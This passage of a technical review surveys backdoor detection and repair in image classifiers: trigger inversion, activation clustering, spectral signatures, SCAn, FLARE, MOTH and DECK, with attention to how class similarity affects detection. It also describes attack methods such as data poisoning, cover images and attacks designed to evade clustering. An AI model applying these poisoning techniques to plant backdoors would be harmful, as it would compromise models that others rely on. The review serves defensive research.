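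CSO improved detection in most of these tests. It also reduced MMBD's false alarms, although on CIFAR-10 they fell only from 7 to 2 in 50 trials. Those trials involved only ten clean networks, so one or two unusual networks could account for much of the difference. MMBD's false-alarm rate also fell by ten percentage points on GTSRB and TinyImageNet. CSO hardly changed Neural Cleanse's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 and lowered it only from 90 to 72 percent on TinyImageNet.

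Cover images made the patch harder for every detector in the table to find. With them, the trigger also sent fewer images from other classes to the target class, 25 percent instead of 54. Even with CSO, MMBD missed 30 percent of these backdoors.

### How much do CIFAR-10 classes overlap?

CSO can work only if a trigger uses different features from the target class. To check whether triggers do, Yang and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between images of the target class and three sets of images: ordinary images of source classes, source images with the trigger, and other images of the target class. They used only the features that the target's mask selects. The last column shows how often MMBD with CSO detected the all-to-one version of each attack.

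| Trigger | Source images | Source images with trigger | Target images | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 92% |
| Faint chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Single pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Faint patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Different pattern for each image (IAD) | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 84% |
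| Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 76% |
| Reduced colour depth (Bpp) | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 36% |

Ordinary images of different classes are fairly similar, with similarities between 0.24 and 0.39. Yang and colleagues note that many CIFAR-10 animals have eyes and legs. These similarities are averages for each attack, so we can't tell from them whether cat images are more similar to dog images than to truck images, or whether detection is harder for similar classes.

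For six of the eight attacks, adding the trigger made source images slightly less similar to the target class, even though the network then classified most of them as the target. These triggers must therefore work mainly through features that real target images do not have. For the other two attacks, IAD and Bpp, the trigger made source images look much more like the target class to the network. Bpp was the hardest to detect, as one would expect if CSO suppresses part of the backdoor along with the class's own features.

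Another experiment suggests that this overlap is not the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues used "dog" as the target class and blended pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. In the strongest version, the similarity between triggered images and real dogs was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 between real dogs, but MMBD with CSO still detected the backdoor in 90 percent of trials. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty with WaNet, IAD and the clean-label attack to unusually low poisoning rates, and report high detection rates after raising the poisoning rates.

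### What TrojAI concluded about trigger inversion

Trigger inversion produced false alarms in round 2, but the TrojAI programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical irregularities in a network's parameters, was faster but became much less effective on large, complex networks.

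The organisers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the first four image-classification rounds, a team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92 with trigger inversion. Another team using the same general approach scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds. Filtering out natural triggers with EX-RAY raised Liu and colleagues' AUC from 0.74 with ABS alone to 0.89 in the round 2 test, and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

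A scanner can also reach the wrong conclusion by stopping its search too early. The Purdue team observed that a planted trigger usually shrinks quickly during the search, but in one network the trigger for the real target was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation. Their scanner, K-Arm, therefore uses both the current size of each trigger and how fast it is shrinking to pick the most promising classes, and spends most of its time on those. This reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

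A team at Indiana University studied why some backdoors are harder to detect than others. They defined a distance $d$ between what a clean network and a backdoored one learn, and argued that a smaller distance makes detection harder. They proved that

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)P \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}P$$

where $P$ is the probability of an image on which the trigger would work. The number $\beta$ measures how common triggered images are in what the backdoored network has learned, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. $\kappa$ measures how much rarer triggered images are in ordinary data than the same images without the trigger. $\Delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the backdoored network's behaviour on triggered images differs from a clean network's.

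This result suggests when class similarity could help hide a backdoor. If a clean network already classifies many triggered cats as dogs, $\Delta$ is smaller and the backdoored network can be closer to a clean one. But an artificial patch almost never appears in ordinary images, so $\kappa$ is very large and $\Delta$ has almost no effect on the bound. Similarity should matter more for a trigger that occurs naturally, such as sunglasses. The Indiana team did not compare class pairs to test this prediction.

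Reese and colleagues also list several limits of trigger inversion. It takes a lot of computation and assumes that the trigger is small and works the same way on every image. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same class, or when a trigger is designed to look like an ordinary pattern in the data.

Researchers also disagree about whether a natural trigger should count as a false alarm. Liu and colleagues argue that it should, because natural triggers between similar classes are unavoidable and the network's makers have done nothing wrong. They suggest that makers publish measures of class similarity with each network, so users know which classes it may confuse. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just like a planted one. They also found that scanners can reveal mistakes in what a network has learned, such as relying on a grassy background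 to recognise cows.

The distinction between planted and natural triggers matters when someone tries to repair the network. Liu and colleagues took five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and retrained them on images that contained the recovered triggers but had correct labels. The average size of the smallest planted trigger rose from 19 to 97, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. For natural triggers, the size rose only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by nearly three points. A network can unlearn an unrelated patch with little loss of accuracy, but it may need the features in a natural trigger to tell the two classes apart.

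## Can poisoned training images be told apart from the class they hide in?

A defender who has the training data as well as the trained network can look for the poisoned images themselves. Suppose an attacker adds 500 cat images with a white square to the CIFAR-10 training set and labels them "dog". The defender trains a network on this data and looks at where the 5,500 images labelled "dog" lie in feature space. The network classifies nearly all of them as dogs, but it recognises the real dogs by their faces and bodies and the stamped cats by the square. If this difference affects the features, the images form two clusters, a large one of real dogs and a small one of stamped cats. Researchers call this tendency latent separability.

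The defences based on it use different methods to decide whether a second cluster exists, and each method assumes something about how the images of a clean class are distributed.

### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, one of the earliest of these defences. The method takes the features from the network's last hidden layer for all images that the network assigns to one class, and compresses them to ten numbers per image. The k-means algorithm then divides the images into two groups. It places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each image to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its group.

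Because k-means produces two groups even when a class is clean, the defender needs a way to tell whether the split means anything. One option is to compare the sizes. When 15 percent of the images with a given label were poisoned, the smaller group usually contained about 15 percent of them. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the groups are. For image $i$ it is

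$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the average distance to the other images in its own group and $b_i$ is the average distance to the images in the other group. With $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = 5$ the score is 0.6, and with $a_i = 4$ and $b_i = 5$ it is only 0.2. In the experiments, clean classes had average scores of up to 0.11, while poisoned ones ranged from 0.09 to 0.33, so the two ranges overlapped slightly.

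Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new network without the suspicious group and then using it to classify that group. For six poisoned digit classes, the new network assigned 90 to 98 percent of the removed images to their source class. Similar classes could cause a false alarm, because a network trained without the most catlike dogs might classify those dogs as cats.

Activation clustering assumes that a clean class forms a single cluster and that poisoned images are a minority of their class. The attack on "airplane" in the first section would break the second assumption, since half of the images with that label were poisoned.

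On MNIST, with a trigger that caused each digit to be classified as the next one up and 10 percent of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97 percent of images correctly into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave only 58.6 percent, so the separation comes mostly from what the network has learned. Accuracy for the ten digit pairs ranged from 99.89 to 100 percent, so similarity between digits could have made almost no difference.

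### The direction of greatest variation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned images along a single direction in feature space. For each class, their method subtracts the average feature vector $\bar\phi$ from that of every image and finds the direction $v$ in which the images vary most. The outlier score of image $x_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \big((\phi(x_i) - \bar{\phi}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

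A group of poisoned images far from the rest stretches the cloud towards itself, so the direction $v$ points roughly at the group, and its images get the highest scores. When the researchers labelled cars with one altered pixel as "cat", the top singular value, which measures variation along $v$, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest value rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker targeted, so they remove the highest-scoring images from every class and then retrain the network. The number they remove from each class is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned images they expect. A defender who expects up to 500 poisoned images would discard 750 images from each CIFAR-10 class, or 7,500 in total.

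The researchers proved that the method can separate the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{p}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average positions of the groups, $p$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If a tenth of the class is poisoned, the averages must be at least $\sqrt{60}\,\sigma$, or about $7.7\sigma$, apart. If a hundredth is poisoned, they must be about $24.5\sigma$ apart. This condition guarantees separation, but the method may also work with smaller gaps.

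### Comparing a class with the others

Both defences examine each class separately, which can fail when the backdoor is source-specific. Tang and colleagues used cover images to confine a backdoor to one source class, and found that these images also made the poisoned images harder to tell apart from the target class. They set activation clustering to detect 95 percent of poisoned classes. It raised no false alarms against ordinary backdoors, but with cover images it wrongly flagged 21 percent of clean classes on CIFAR-10 and 78 percent on GTSRB.

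Their own defence, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), uses the other classes to work out how much a clean class should vary. It treats the feature vector $r$ of an image in class $t$ as a sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in the class. The variation $e$ comes from things like pose and lighting, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class. A small set of clean images is therefore enough to estimate $e$'s covariance matrix $S$, which measures how much features normally vary in each direction.

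For each class, SCAn tests whether the images fit better as one normal distribution or as two with different centres, all with covariance $S$. It finds the best division into two groups by starting from a random one and improving it step by step, then computes

$$J_t = \sum_{r} \Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top} S^{-1} (r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^{\top} S^{-1} (r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$. $J_t$ is large when two centres fit the images much better than one. The matrix $S^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which images of one class hardly differ, so SCAn can detect a gap that k-means would miss. Even a clean class fits two centres slightly better than one. SCAn therefore flags a class only if its $J_t$ is far from the median over all classes, measured in median absolute deviations, much as Neural Cleanse does with trigger sizes.

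With cover images and the same 95 percent detection rate, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15 percent of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. The assumption that classes vary in the same ways is plausible for traffic signs and faces, since any face can smile or turn to the side. SCAn also worked well on CIFAR-10, where the assumption seems less plausible because frogs and ships vary in different ways.

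### What similarity should do

Relabelled images should stand out less when the source and target classes are similar. The size of this effect depends on what determines the images' position in feature space, which researchers have described in different ways.

Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned images stay near their source class. The network still has to distinguish ordinary cats from ordinary dogs, so a cat stamped with the trigger should keep many cat features. In one experiment, they took 4s, 5s and 6s with the trigger and labelled them as a class that combined 7, 8 and 9. In a plot of the features, the poisoned digits lay close to ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. If this is typical, trucks labelled "dog" should be easier to find than cats labelled "dog".

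Tang and colleagues found that, without cover images, the trigger mostly determines where poisoned images lie in the classifier's feature space. When they relabelled traffic signs from two source classes as a third class, the poisoned signs from the two sources largely overlapped but lay apart from genuine signs of the target class. Without cover images, the choice of source class should therefore hardly affect how easily poisoned images can be told apart from the target class.

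The toy model shows how both could be true. The squared distance from triggered source images to real target images in the model is $4m^2 + t^2$, where $2m$ is the distance between the classes and $t$ is the size of the trigger. With a tenth of the class poisoned, Tran and colleagues' condition requires this squared distance to be at least $60\sigma^2$. A trigger of size $8\sigma$ meets the condition even if the classes coincide, because $8^2 = 64$ is more than 60. With a trigger of size $5\sigma$, the class centres must be at least $5.9\sigma$ apart. Similarity should therefore hide poisoned images only when the trigger leaves a fairly weak trace in the features.

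The same applies to SCAn. If it divides the images correctly and $\mu_t$ is the average of the whole class, $J_t$ equals $n\,p(1-p)D^2$, where $n$ is the number of images, $p$ is the fraction that are poisoned, and $D$ is the distance between the two centres relative to the normal variation. Halving $D$ therefore cuts $J_t$, the evidence of poisoning, to a quarter. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, $J_t$ falls from about 4,090 when $D = 3$ to about 1,020 when $D = 1.5$.

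### Eight pairs of classes

Tran and colleagues tested their method on eight pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, although they did not set out to study similarity. They chose four pairs by hand, including cat and dog, and four at random. In three pairs, both classes are animals, and in the other five the attacker relabels a vehicle as an animal. They tested each pair with two or three triggers and with 250 or 500 poisoned images, for 36 runs in total. The table shows totals from the published results.

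| Pairs | Runs | ASR before removal | Poisoned images the method missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to animal | 12 | 96.6–99.9% | 7 of 4,500 |
| Vehicle to animal | 24 | 74.2–99.9% | 128 of 9,000 |

Contrary to expectation, the method missed a smaller share of the poisoned images when the classes were similar. For cat and dog, which Tao and colleagues measured as the closest pair of classes, it missed 5 of 1,500 poisoned images.

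The strength of the backdoors explains most of the gap. The seven runs with an ASR below 90 percent all relabelled a vehicle as an animal, and they account for 120 of the 128 missed images. The method missed at most four images in each of the other 29 runs. A network that has only partly learned the trigger presumably relies on it less, so the poisoned images stay closer to the rest. The trigger's shape, position and colour also varied between runs, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the classes. But they show that similar classes gave poisoned images little protection when the backdoor was strong.

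*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, reports that poisoned and clean images separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. A defence can still disable the backdoor if it misses some poisoned images. In Tran and colleagues' worst run, their method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining lowered the attack success rate from 74 to 2 percent.

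They also tested whether a more varied target class would hide poisoned images better. After they combined cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added automobiles with that label, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues had similar success with their combined class of 7, 8 and 9. They suggest that training does not reward a network for learning differences between images that share a label, so the combined class splits less clearly than its variety would lead one to expect.

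### Typical images and natural triggers

The position of a poisoned image also depends on the image itself. In *Confidence-Driven Sampling for Backdoor Attacks*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how far each CIFAR-10 image lay from the centre of its own class in a clean network, and how far its triggered copy lay from the centre of the target class in a backdoored network. Triggered copies of images typical of their own class lay furthest from the target class. This supports the view that poisoned images keep some of their original features, even when the trigger is a simple patch. The comparison is between individual images, so it does not show whether a typical cat ends up closer to "dog" than to "truck".

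Natural triggers may not produce a second cluster. The 2022 paper *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a test of activation clustering on networks that nobody had poisoned. The researchers compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained images with natural triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. One likely reason is that natural triggers often imitate features of the target class, so the network places the altered images among genuine ones.

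### Similarity between tasks

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, studied a different kind of similarity. They compare the task that a clean network learns with the one that a backdoored network learns. A task here is a probability distribution over pairs of an image and a label. The normal task consists of ordinary images with their correct labels. The backdoor task also includes triggered images with the target label. The backdoor distance between the two distributions, $D_P$ and $D_B$, is

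$$d(D_P, D_B) = \sup_{h}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{D_P}\,h(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{D_B}\,h(x,y)\Big]$$

Here $h$ can be any function that gives each image and label a score between 0 and 1. The distance is the largest difference in average score that any such function gives. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The Indiana team's bound in the last section uses this distance.

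Only triggered images make the backdoor task more distant from the normal one, so the researchers estimate the distance from a sample of $m$ triggered images $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{y}\max\Big\{\frac{\beta}{Z}\,g_b(\tilde{x}_i)_y - \frac{1}{\kappa}\,g_c(\tilde{x}_i)_y,\; 0\Big\}$$

Here $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the probabilities that the backdoored and clean networks give to label $y$. As in the Indiana team's bound, $\beta$ reflects how common triggered images are in the backdoor task, $\kappa$ reflects how rare they are in ordinary data, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. Dividing the backdoor distance by the probability of an image on which the trigger works gives $\alpha$, which can be compared across attacks. The hardest quantity to estimate is $\kappa$. The researchers used an image generator to estimate how likely each picture would be in ordinary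 data, and random sampling to compare the sizes of the regions that triggered and untriggered images occupy.

Class similarity enters through $g_c$, the clean network's outputs on triggered images, but it hardly matters when the trigger is an artificial patch, as expected from the bound. The estimate of $\kappa$ for BadNets on CIFAR-10 was about 400. Suppose one class in ten is the source and $\beta = 0.1$, or one poisoned image for every ten source images. Then $\alpha/\beta$ would be 0.99 if the clean network never predicted the target class, and still about 0.97 if it always predicted that class with full confidence. Two classes can therefore be very similar while the normal and backdoor tasks remain far apart.

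### Does a small backdoor distance prevent detection?

The researchers proved that a small backdoor distance limits how well a defender can detect a difference between average features. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed features, the usual test statistic for such a difference has an upper limit proportional to $\alpha^2$, so halving the distance cuts the limit to a quarter.

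A test of this idea used 200 clean networks trained on each of four datasets, and 200 backdoored networks for each combination of six attacks and the four datasets. The test ran six detectors on these networks. For each combination, the best detector's accuracy was rescaled so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect detection. Across the 24 combinations, this score had a correlation of 0.98 with backdoor distance.

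That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends mainly on two attacks. The other four had distances close to 1 and were almost perfectly detectable. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers adjusted a single attack on CIFAR-10 to nine different distances and again found a correlation of 0.98.

The table shows how accurately activation clustering and SCAn distinguished backdoored from clean CIFAR-10 networks, where guessing would give 50 percent.

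| Attack | Backdoor distance ($\alpha/\beta$) | Activation clustering | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.98 | 98% | 100% |
| Faint waves, labels left correct | 0.99 | 99% | 100% |
| Two pictures combined | 1.00 | 90% | 95% |
| Different pattern for each image | 1.00 | 66% | 74% |
| Wasserstein Backdoor | 0.67 | 60% | 70% |
| Attack designed for a small distance | 0.37 | 55% | 63% |

As the last two rows show, an attacker can deliberately suppress the separation. Both methods also had difficulty detecting the attack that uses a different pattern for each image, although its backdoor distance was 1.00. Another detector, which compares the networks' outputs, identified this attack with 98 percent accuracy. So a large distance means that some detector may succeed, but not necessarily one that looks for clusters.

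Tang and colleagues chose the source and target classes at random for each network and averaged the results. Their experiments explain differences between types of attack, but not between pairs of classes.

### Looking beyond the last layer

Poisoned images can also be separate from clean ones in some layers of a network and mixed with them in others. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) plotted the features of 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about a tenth of them poisoned, at several layers of a ResNet-18 in *FLARE*. When the attack used a BadNets patch to shift each class to the next one on the list, the poisoned images were clearly separate in early and middle layers, but less so in deeper ones. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, they were not clearly separate in most layers. These are visual judgements from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

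The first result differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who used the same kind of mapping and found almost perfect separation in the last hidden layer. Their images were handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs.

The structure of the backdoor may explain why separation fades. Near the end of the network, features mainly reflect the class the network will predict. If it classifies cat images with the trigger as "deer" and deer images with the trigger as "dog", the two groups must have different features there, even though they share a trigger. This could also help explain why most defences did poorly against the multi-target attacks of Wang and colleagues.

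Hou and colleagues designed FLARE to use every layer. For each image, it records the most unusual value in each feature map, the grid of numbers that one filter produces. It then clusters the whole training set at once to find a compact group of images that share a trigger. Differences between classes interfere with this because clean images split into separate clusters by class in the last layers. FLARE therefore drops layers one at a time, starting from the end, until most clean images form a single stable cluster. It then divides the data in two and labels the more stable cluster as poisoned.

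Similarity between the source and target classes should matter less for FLARE than for methods that search within one class, because FLARE is designed to remove class differences before searching for the trigger. The researchers report that it works against 22 attacks, including some with several targets. In single-target tests, the researchers always used class 0 as the target, so they did not check whether the choice of target affects detection.

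## Does pushing classes further apart protect a model?

Backdoors are hard to detect partly because unpoisoned networks also have small patterns that flip one class to another. A network's owner can try to remove all such patterns, planted or natural, by retraining the network until only a large pattern can cause a flip. Tao and colleagues, who proposed class distance as a measure, also developed a method for increasing it, called MOTH (for "model orthogonalization"). MOTH further trains a finished network, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

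### How MOTH hardens a pair of classes

In each round, MOTH works on one pair of classes, such as cat and dog. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network classify cats as dogs, and the smallest that makes it classify dogs as cats. It then adds the first pattern to cat images and the second to dog images, and trains the network on these images with their correct labels. Training on stamped cats labelled "cat" teaches the network not to treat the pattern as evidence for "dog", much as training on cover images does. The next search must then find a larger pattern, or one that relies on other features. MOTH stops when the network's accuracy has dropped by a preset amount.

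It trains on both patterns at once because a single boundary separates the two classes. Take the earlier example of a network with one feature, where cats are centred on 0, dogs on 10, and the boundary is at 3. Training only on stamped cats might push the boundary to 7. A typical cat would then have to move 7 units to be classified as a dog, but a typical dog would have to move only 3 to be classified as a cat. Training on stamped dogs would push the boundary back. Tao and colleagues saw this when they trained the two directions in separate rounds. Between rounds 250 and 400, the distance from airplane to deer shrank while the distance from deer to airplane kept growing. When they trained both directions together, both distances grew steadily.

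Both distances can grow because a boundary between classes with several features can turn as well as shift. Suppose the class centres are $2m$ apart and a straight boundary passes through the midpoint. If the boundary's perpendicular is at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the centres, the shortest distance from either centre to the boundary is

$$d = m\cos\theta$$

At 60 degrees this is $m/2$. Turning the boundary until it crosses the line at a right angle doubles both distances to $m$, hence the name "orthogonalization". No straight boundary can give both classes a distance greater than $m$, so this maximum is small when the class centres are close together. The formula is only a simplification, because a deep network's boundaries are curved and MOTH measures distance in changed pixels.

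CIFAR-10 has 45 unordered pairs of classes, and the 43 traffic signs of GTSRB have 903. To save time, MOTH gives priority to pairs whose distance is still growing. It scores each direction by its recent growth:

$$v_{s\to t} = \sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{q-i}\frac{d^{\,i}_{s\to t} - d^{\,i-1}_{s\to t}}{d^{\,i-1}_{s\to t}}$$

Here $d^{\,i}_{s\to t}$ is the size of the pattern the $i$-th time MOTH works on the pair, and $q$ is the number of times so far. If the size grows from 40 to 50 and then to 55, the growth rates are 25 and 10 percent. The older rate counts half, so the score is 0.225. If the size stays at 40, the score is 0.

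Early in training there is little growth to measure, so MOTH uses a rough estimate of how different the classes are. It also picks a random pair in about 30 percent of rounds, so that pairs with slow early growth can still be chosen. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, hardening took 30 minutes with this scheduling and 120 minutes without it. The average distance was about the same either way, but accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points with scheduling and 2.7 without it.

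### How well it works

The table compares several ways of training that ResNet-20. Adversarial training uses images that a program has individually altered to fool the network, again with correct labels.

| Training | Accuracy | Average class distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 53.49 |
| MOTH, directions trained separately | 90.69% | 94.16 |
| MOTH | 90.34% | 109.70 |
| Adversarial training | 74.87% | 209.59 |
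| Adversarial training, then MOTH | 74.04% | 270.57 |

Adversarial training produced almost twice the distance that MOTH did, but it lowered accuracy by more than 16 points. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, MOTH gave one network both a larger distance than adversarial training did (131 compared with 90) and higher accuracy (95.0 percent compared with 91.6 percent).

MOTH trains against patterns from one kind of search, so its gains might not carry over to patterns from another. To check this, Tao and colleagues measured a second CIFAR-10 network with the ABS scanner, and the average distance still rose from 166 to 490. MOTH did not make the ResNet-20 more resistant to adversarial examples. It moves the boundary away from each class as a whole, but individual images can still lie close to it.

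The researchers tested whether MOTH removes planted backdoors by applying it to 59 poisoned networks from round 4 of TrojAI. Each network had a source-specific backdoor triggered by a polygon. Using 5 percent of the original training data, MOTH reduced the average attack success rate from almost 100 percent to about 1 percent, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. The best of three other repair methods left an average attack success rate of 26.75 percent.

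Neural Cleanse's repair method fully removed only 7 of the 59 backdoors. It retrains the network on the smallest pattern it can find, which may be a natural trigger between two similar classes instead of the planted one. MOTH avoids this problem because it doesn't need to identify which pair of classes the attacker chose.

Hardening also reduced false alarms. The top team's scanner had flagged 32 clean round 4 networks as backdoored. After Tao and colleagues hardened them, the scanner flagged only six of them, and it still found all the backdoored networks it had found before. This is good evidence that makers could prevent false alarms by hardening their networks before releasing them. The result is less useful to someone who receives an unknown network, because Tao and colleagues hardened only networks they knew to be clean, and hardening a backdoored network would probably remove the evidence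 along with the backdoor.

MOTH was weaker against composite backdoors, whose triggers mix features from existing classes. On CIFAR-10, it lowered one such attack's success rate only from 87.6 to 44.5 percent. These triggers are large, and the network needs their features to recognise ordinary images.

### Similar classes have less room to move apart

Tao and colleagues measured how far apart a few pairs of CIFAR-10 classes could move during training. The distance between bird and horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 rounds and then stopped growing. The distance between deer and horse hardly grew, which the researchers attribute to how similar the two animals are.

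The distances before hardening did not predict this difference. In the most careful measurements of an unpoisoned ResNet-20, bird to horse was 52 and deer to horse was 50. (The training figure of 37 is lower, probably because MOTH uses small batches of images.) Two pairs can therefore start equally close for different reasons, since the network may rely on a shortcut that it can unlearn, or the classes may really look alike. These few pairs illustrate the possibility but are too few to establish how class similarity relates to the amount that hardening can increase the distance.

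The average distance between classes can be a misleading measure of protection. An attacker who can choose the classes will look for the closest pair, and the average can double while that pair barely changes. MOTH's scheduling may add to the problem because, by design, it spends less time on pairs whose distance grows slowly. Tao and colleagues' colour map of the gains for all 90 CIFAR-10 pairs shows clear improvement for most pairs but gives no exact values.

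The six remaining false alarms show how this limit affects a scanner. In one of the networks, two traffic signs were identical except for an arrow in the centre. Hardening more than doubled the distance between them, from 1,842 to 3,964, which corresponds to a patch of about 36 by 36 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. The planted trigger used for comparison had a size of 4,215. A scanner relying on size alone would have to flag both patterns or neither.

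Tao and colleagues recommend, as EX-RAY does, that makers publish such measurements with their networks. If someone later poisoned a hardened network, one of its class distances would become suspiciously small.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

MOTH's measure of distance suits patches but not photo filters, which change almost every pixel even when the result looks natural. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) extended hardening to such triggers in *DECK*. They found that a change in colour tone could make a normally trained ImageNet network classify 96 percent of fish images as birds.

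To find these changes, DECK uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to convert each image into features. An adjustable layer alters the features, and a decoder turns them back into an image. DECK adjusts the layer until the classifier assigns most images of one class to another, with penalties that keep each image close to the original. It then trains the classifier on the altered images with their correct labels, choosing class pairs much as MOTH does. DECK measures class distance by how much the alteration changes the pretrained network's features.

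The next table gives this whole-image distance, averaged over all pairs of classes.

| Network | Ordinary training | After MOTH | After DECK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 37.9 |
| SVHN, ResNet-32 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 87.2 |
| Average of five networks | 26.2 | 25.3 | 44.6 |

MOTH had almost no effect on average, and on the SVHN ResNet-32 it reduced the whole-image distance by about a quarter, even though it nearly tripled the patch distance, from 55 to 161. Pushing classes apart by one measure can therefore bring them closer by another. The researchers also tried using neural collapse, the tendency of long training to space the class centres evenly in feature space, but report that this did not increase the distance.

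DECK's advantage also held for planted backdoors. On 16 networks with five kinds of triggers that covered the whole image or were hard to see, it lowered the average ASR from 97 to 5 percent, while MOTH lowered it to 32 percent. On 34 TrojAI networks with photo-filter backdoors, the average ASR after DECK was 0.55 percent, and MOTH repaired 28 of the 34. DECK also eliminated all 14 false alarms that a scanner had raised on clean networks.

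Tao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about DECK and applies it while poisoning a CIFAR-10 network. With 20 percent of the data poisoned, the ASR was 60 percent and clean accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 92 percent for a clean network. With 50 percent poisoned, the ASR rose to 75 percent but clean accuracy fell to 68 percent. Applying DECK again lowered the ASR to 10 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second. The attacker wants to bring classes together, which conflicts with hardening, and in this test the conflict reduced clean accuracy enough for an owner to notice. The test covered only one network and one form of attack.

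DECK's distance results are all averages over pairs of classes. For the larger TrojAI networks, DECK measured only 20 random pairs per network. A network with 45 classes has 1,980 ordered pairs, so a sample of 20 would usually miss a pair of nearly identical signs.

### Recent defences that use class geometry

More recent methods concentrate on the attacker's target class. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) uses the directions between class averages in feature space. If the target is dog, the direction for cats runs from the average cat to the average dog. The researchers found that a trigger moves images in roughly this direction in the network's later layers. They retrain the network on a small set of clean images and add a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_o$:

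$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_o + \lambda \cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_p,\; \mu_t - \mu_c\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_t$ are the averages of the image's own class and the target class. In feature space, the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_p$ points from $\mu_c$ towards the image, so the penalty is high for a cat image that lies on the dog side of the average cat. With the average cat at (4, 1) and the average dog at (5, 2), a cat at (5, 1.5) has a cosine of 0.95, while one at (3, 1) has a cosine of $-0.71$.

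Because the cosine doesn't depend on length, the penalty is the same for near and far targets. It discourages movement towards the target but doesn't directly require a wider gap. It could also cause problems for similar classes, since many ordinary cats look a little like dogs.

With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method reduced the ASR of a BadNets attack from 88.9 to 0.8 percent, and accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.7 percent. Ordinary retraining on clean images lowered the ASR to 8.4 percent with no loss of accuracy, so this was a fairly easy case. Against a trigger blended faintly into the image, the method lowered the ASR to 4.9 percent, while ordinary retraining left it at 92.4 percent, but the method also reduced accuracy by seven points. On TinyImageNet, it left an ASR of 18 percent for BadNets and reduced accuracy by almost nine points.

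Amula and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need to know the target class. It treats each class in turn as the target, which they say keeps the class averages well separated. Against a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one on the list, this version lowered the attack success rate from 85 to 1 percent.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) widens the gap between the network's scores. The defender first identifies the likely target class $c$ by training the network to misclassify clean images and seeing which class it then favours. For every clean image of another class, the method adds the loss

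$$\max\big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j\neq c} z_j + m_1\big)$$

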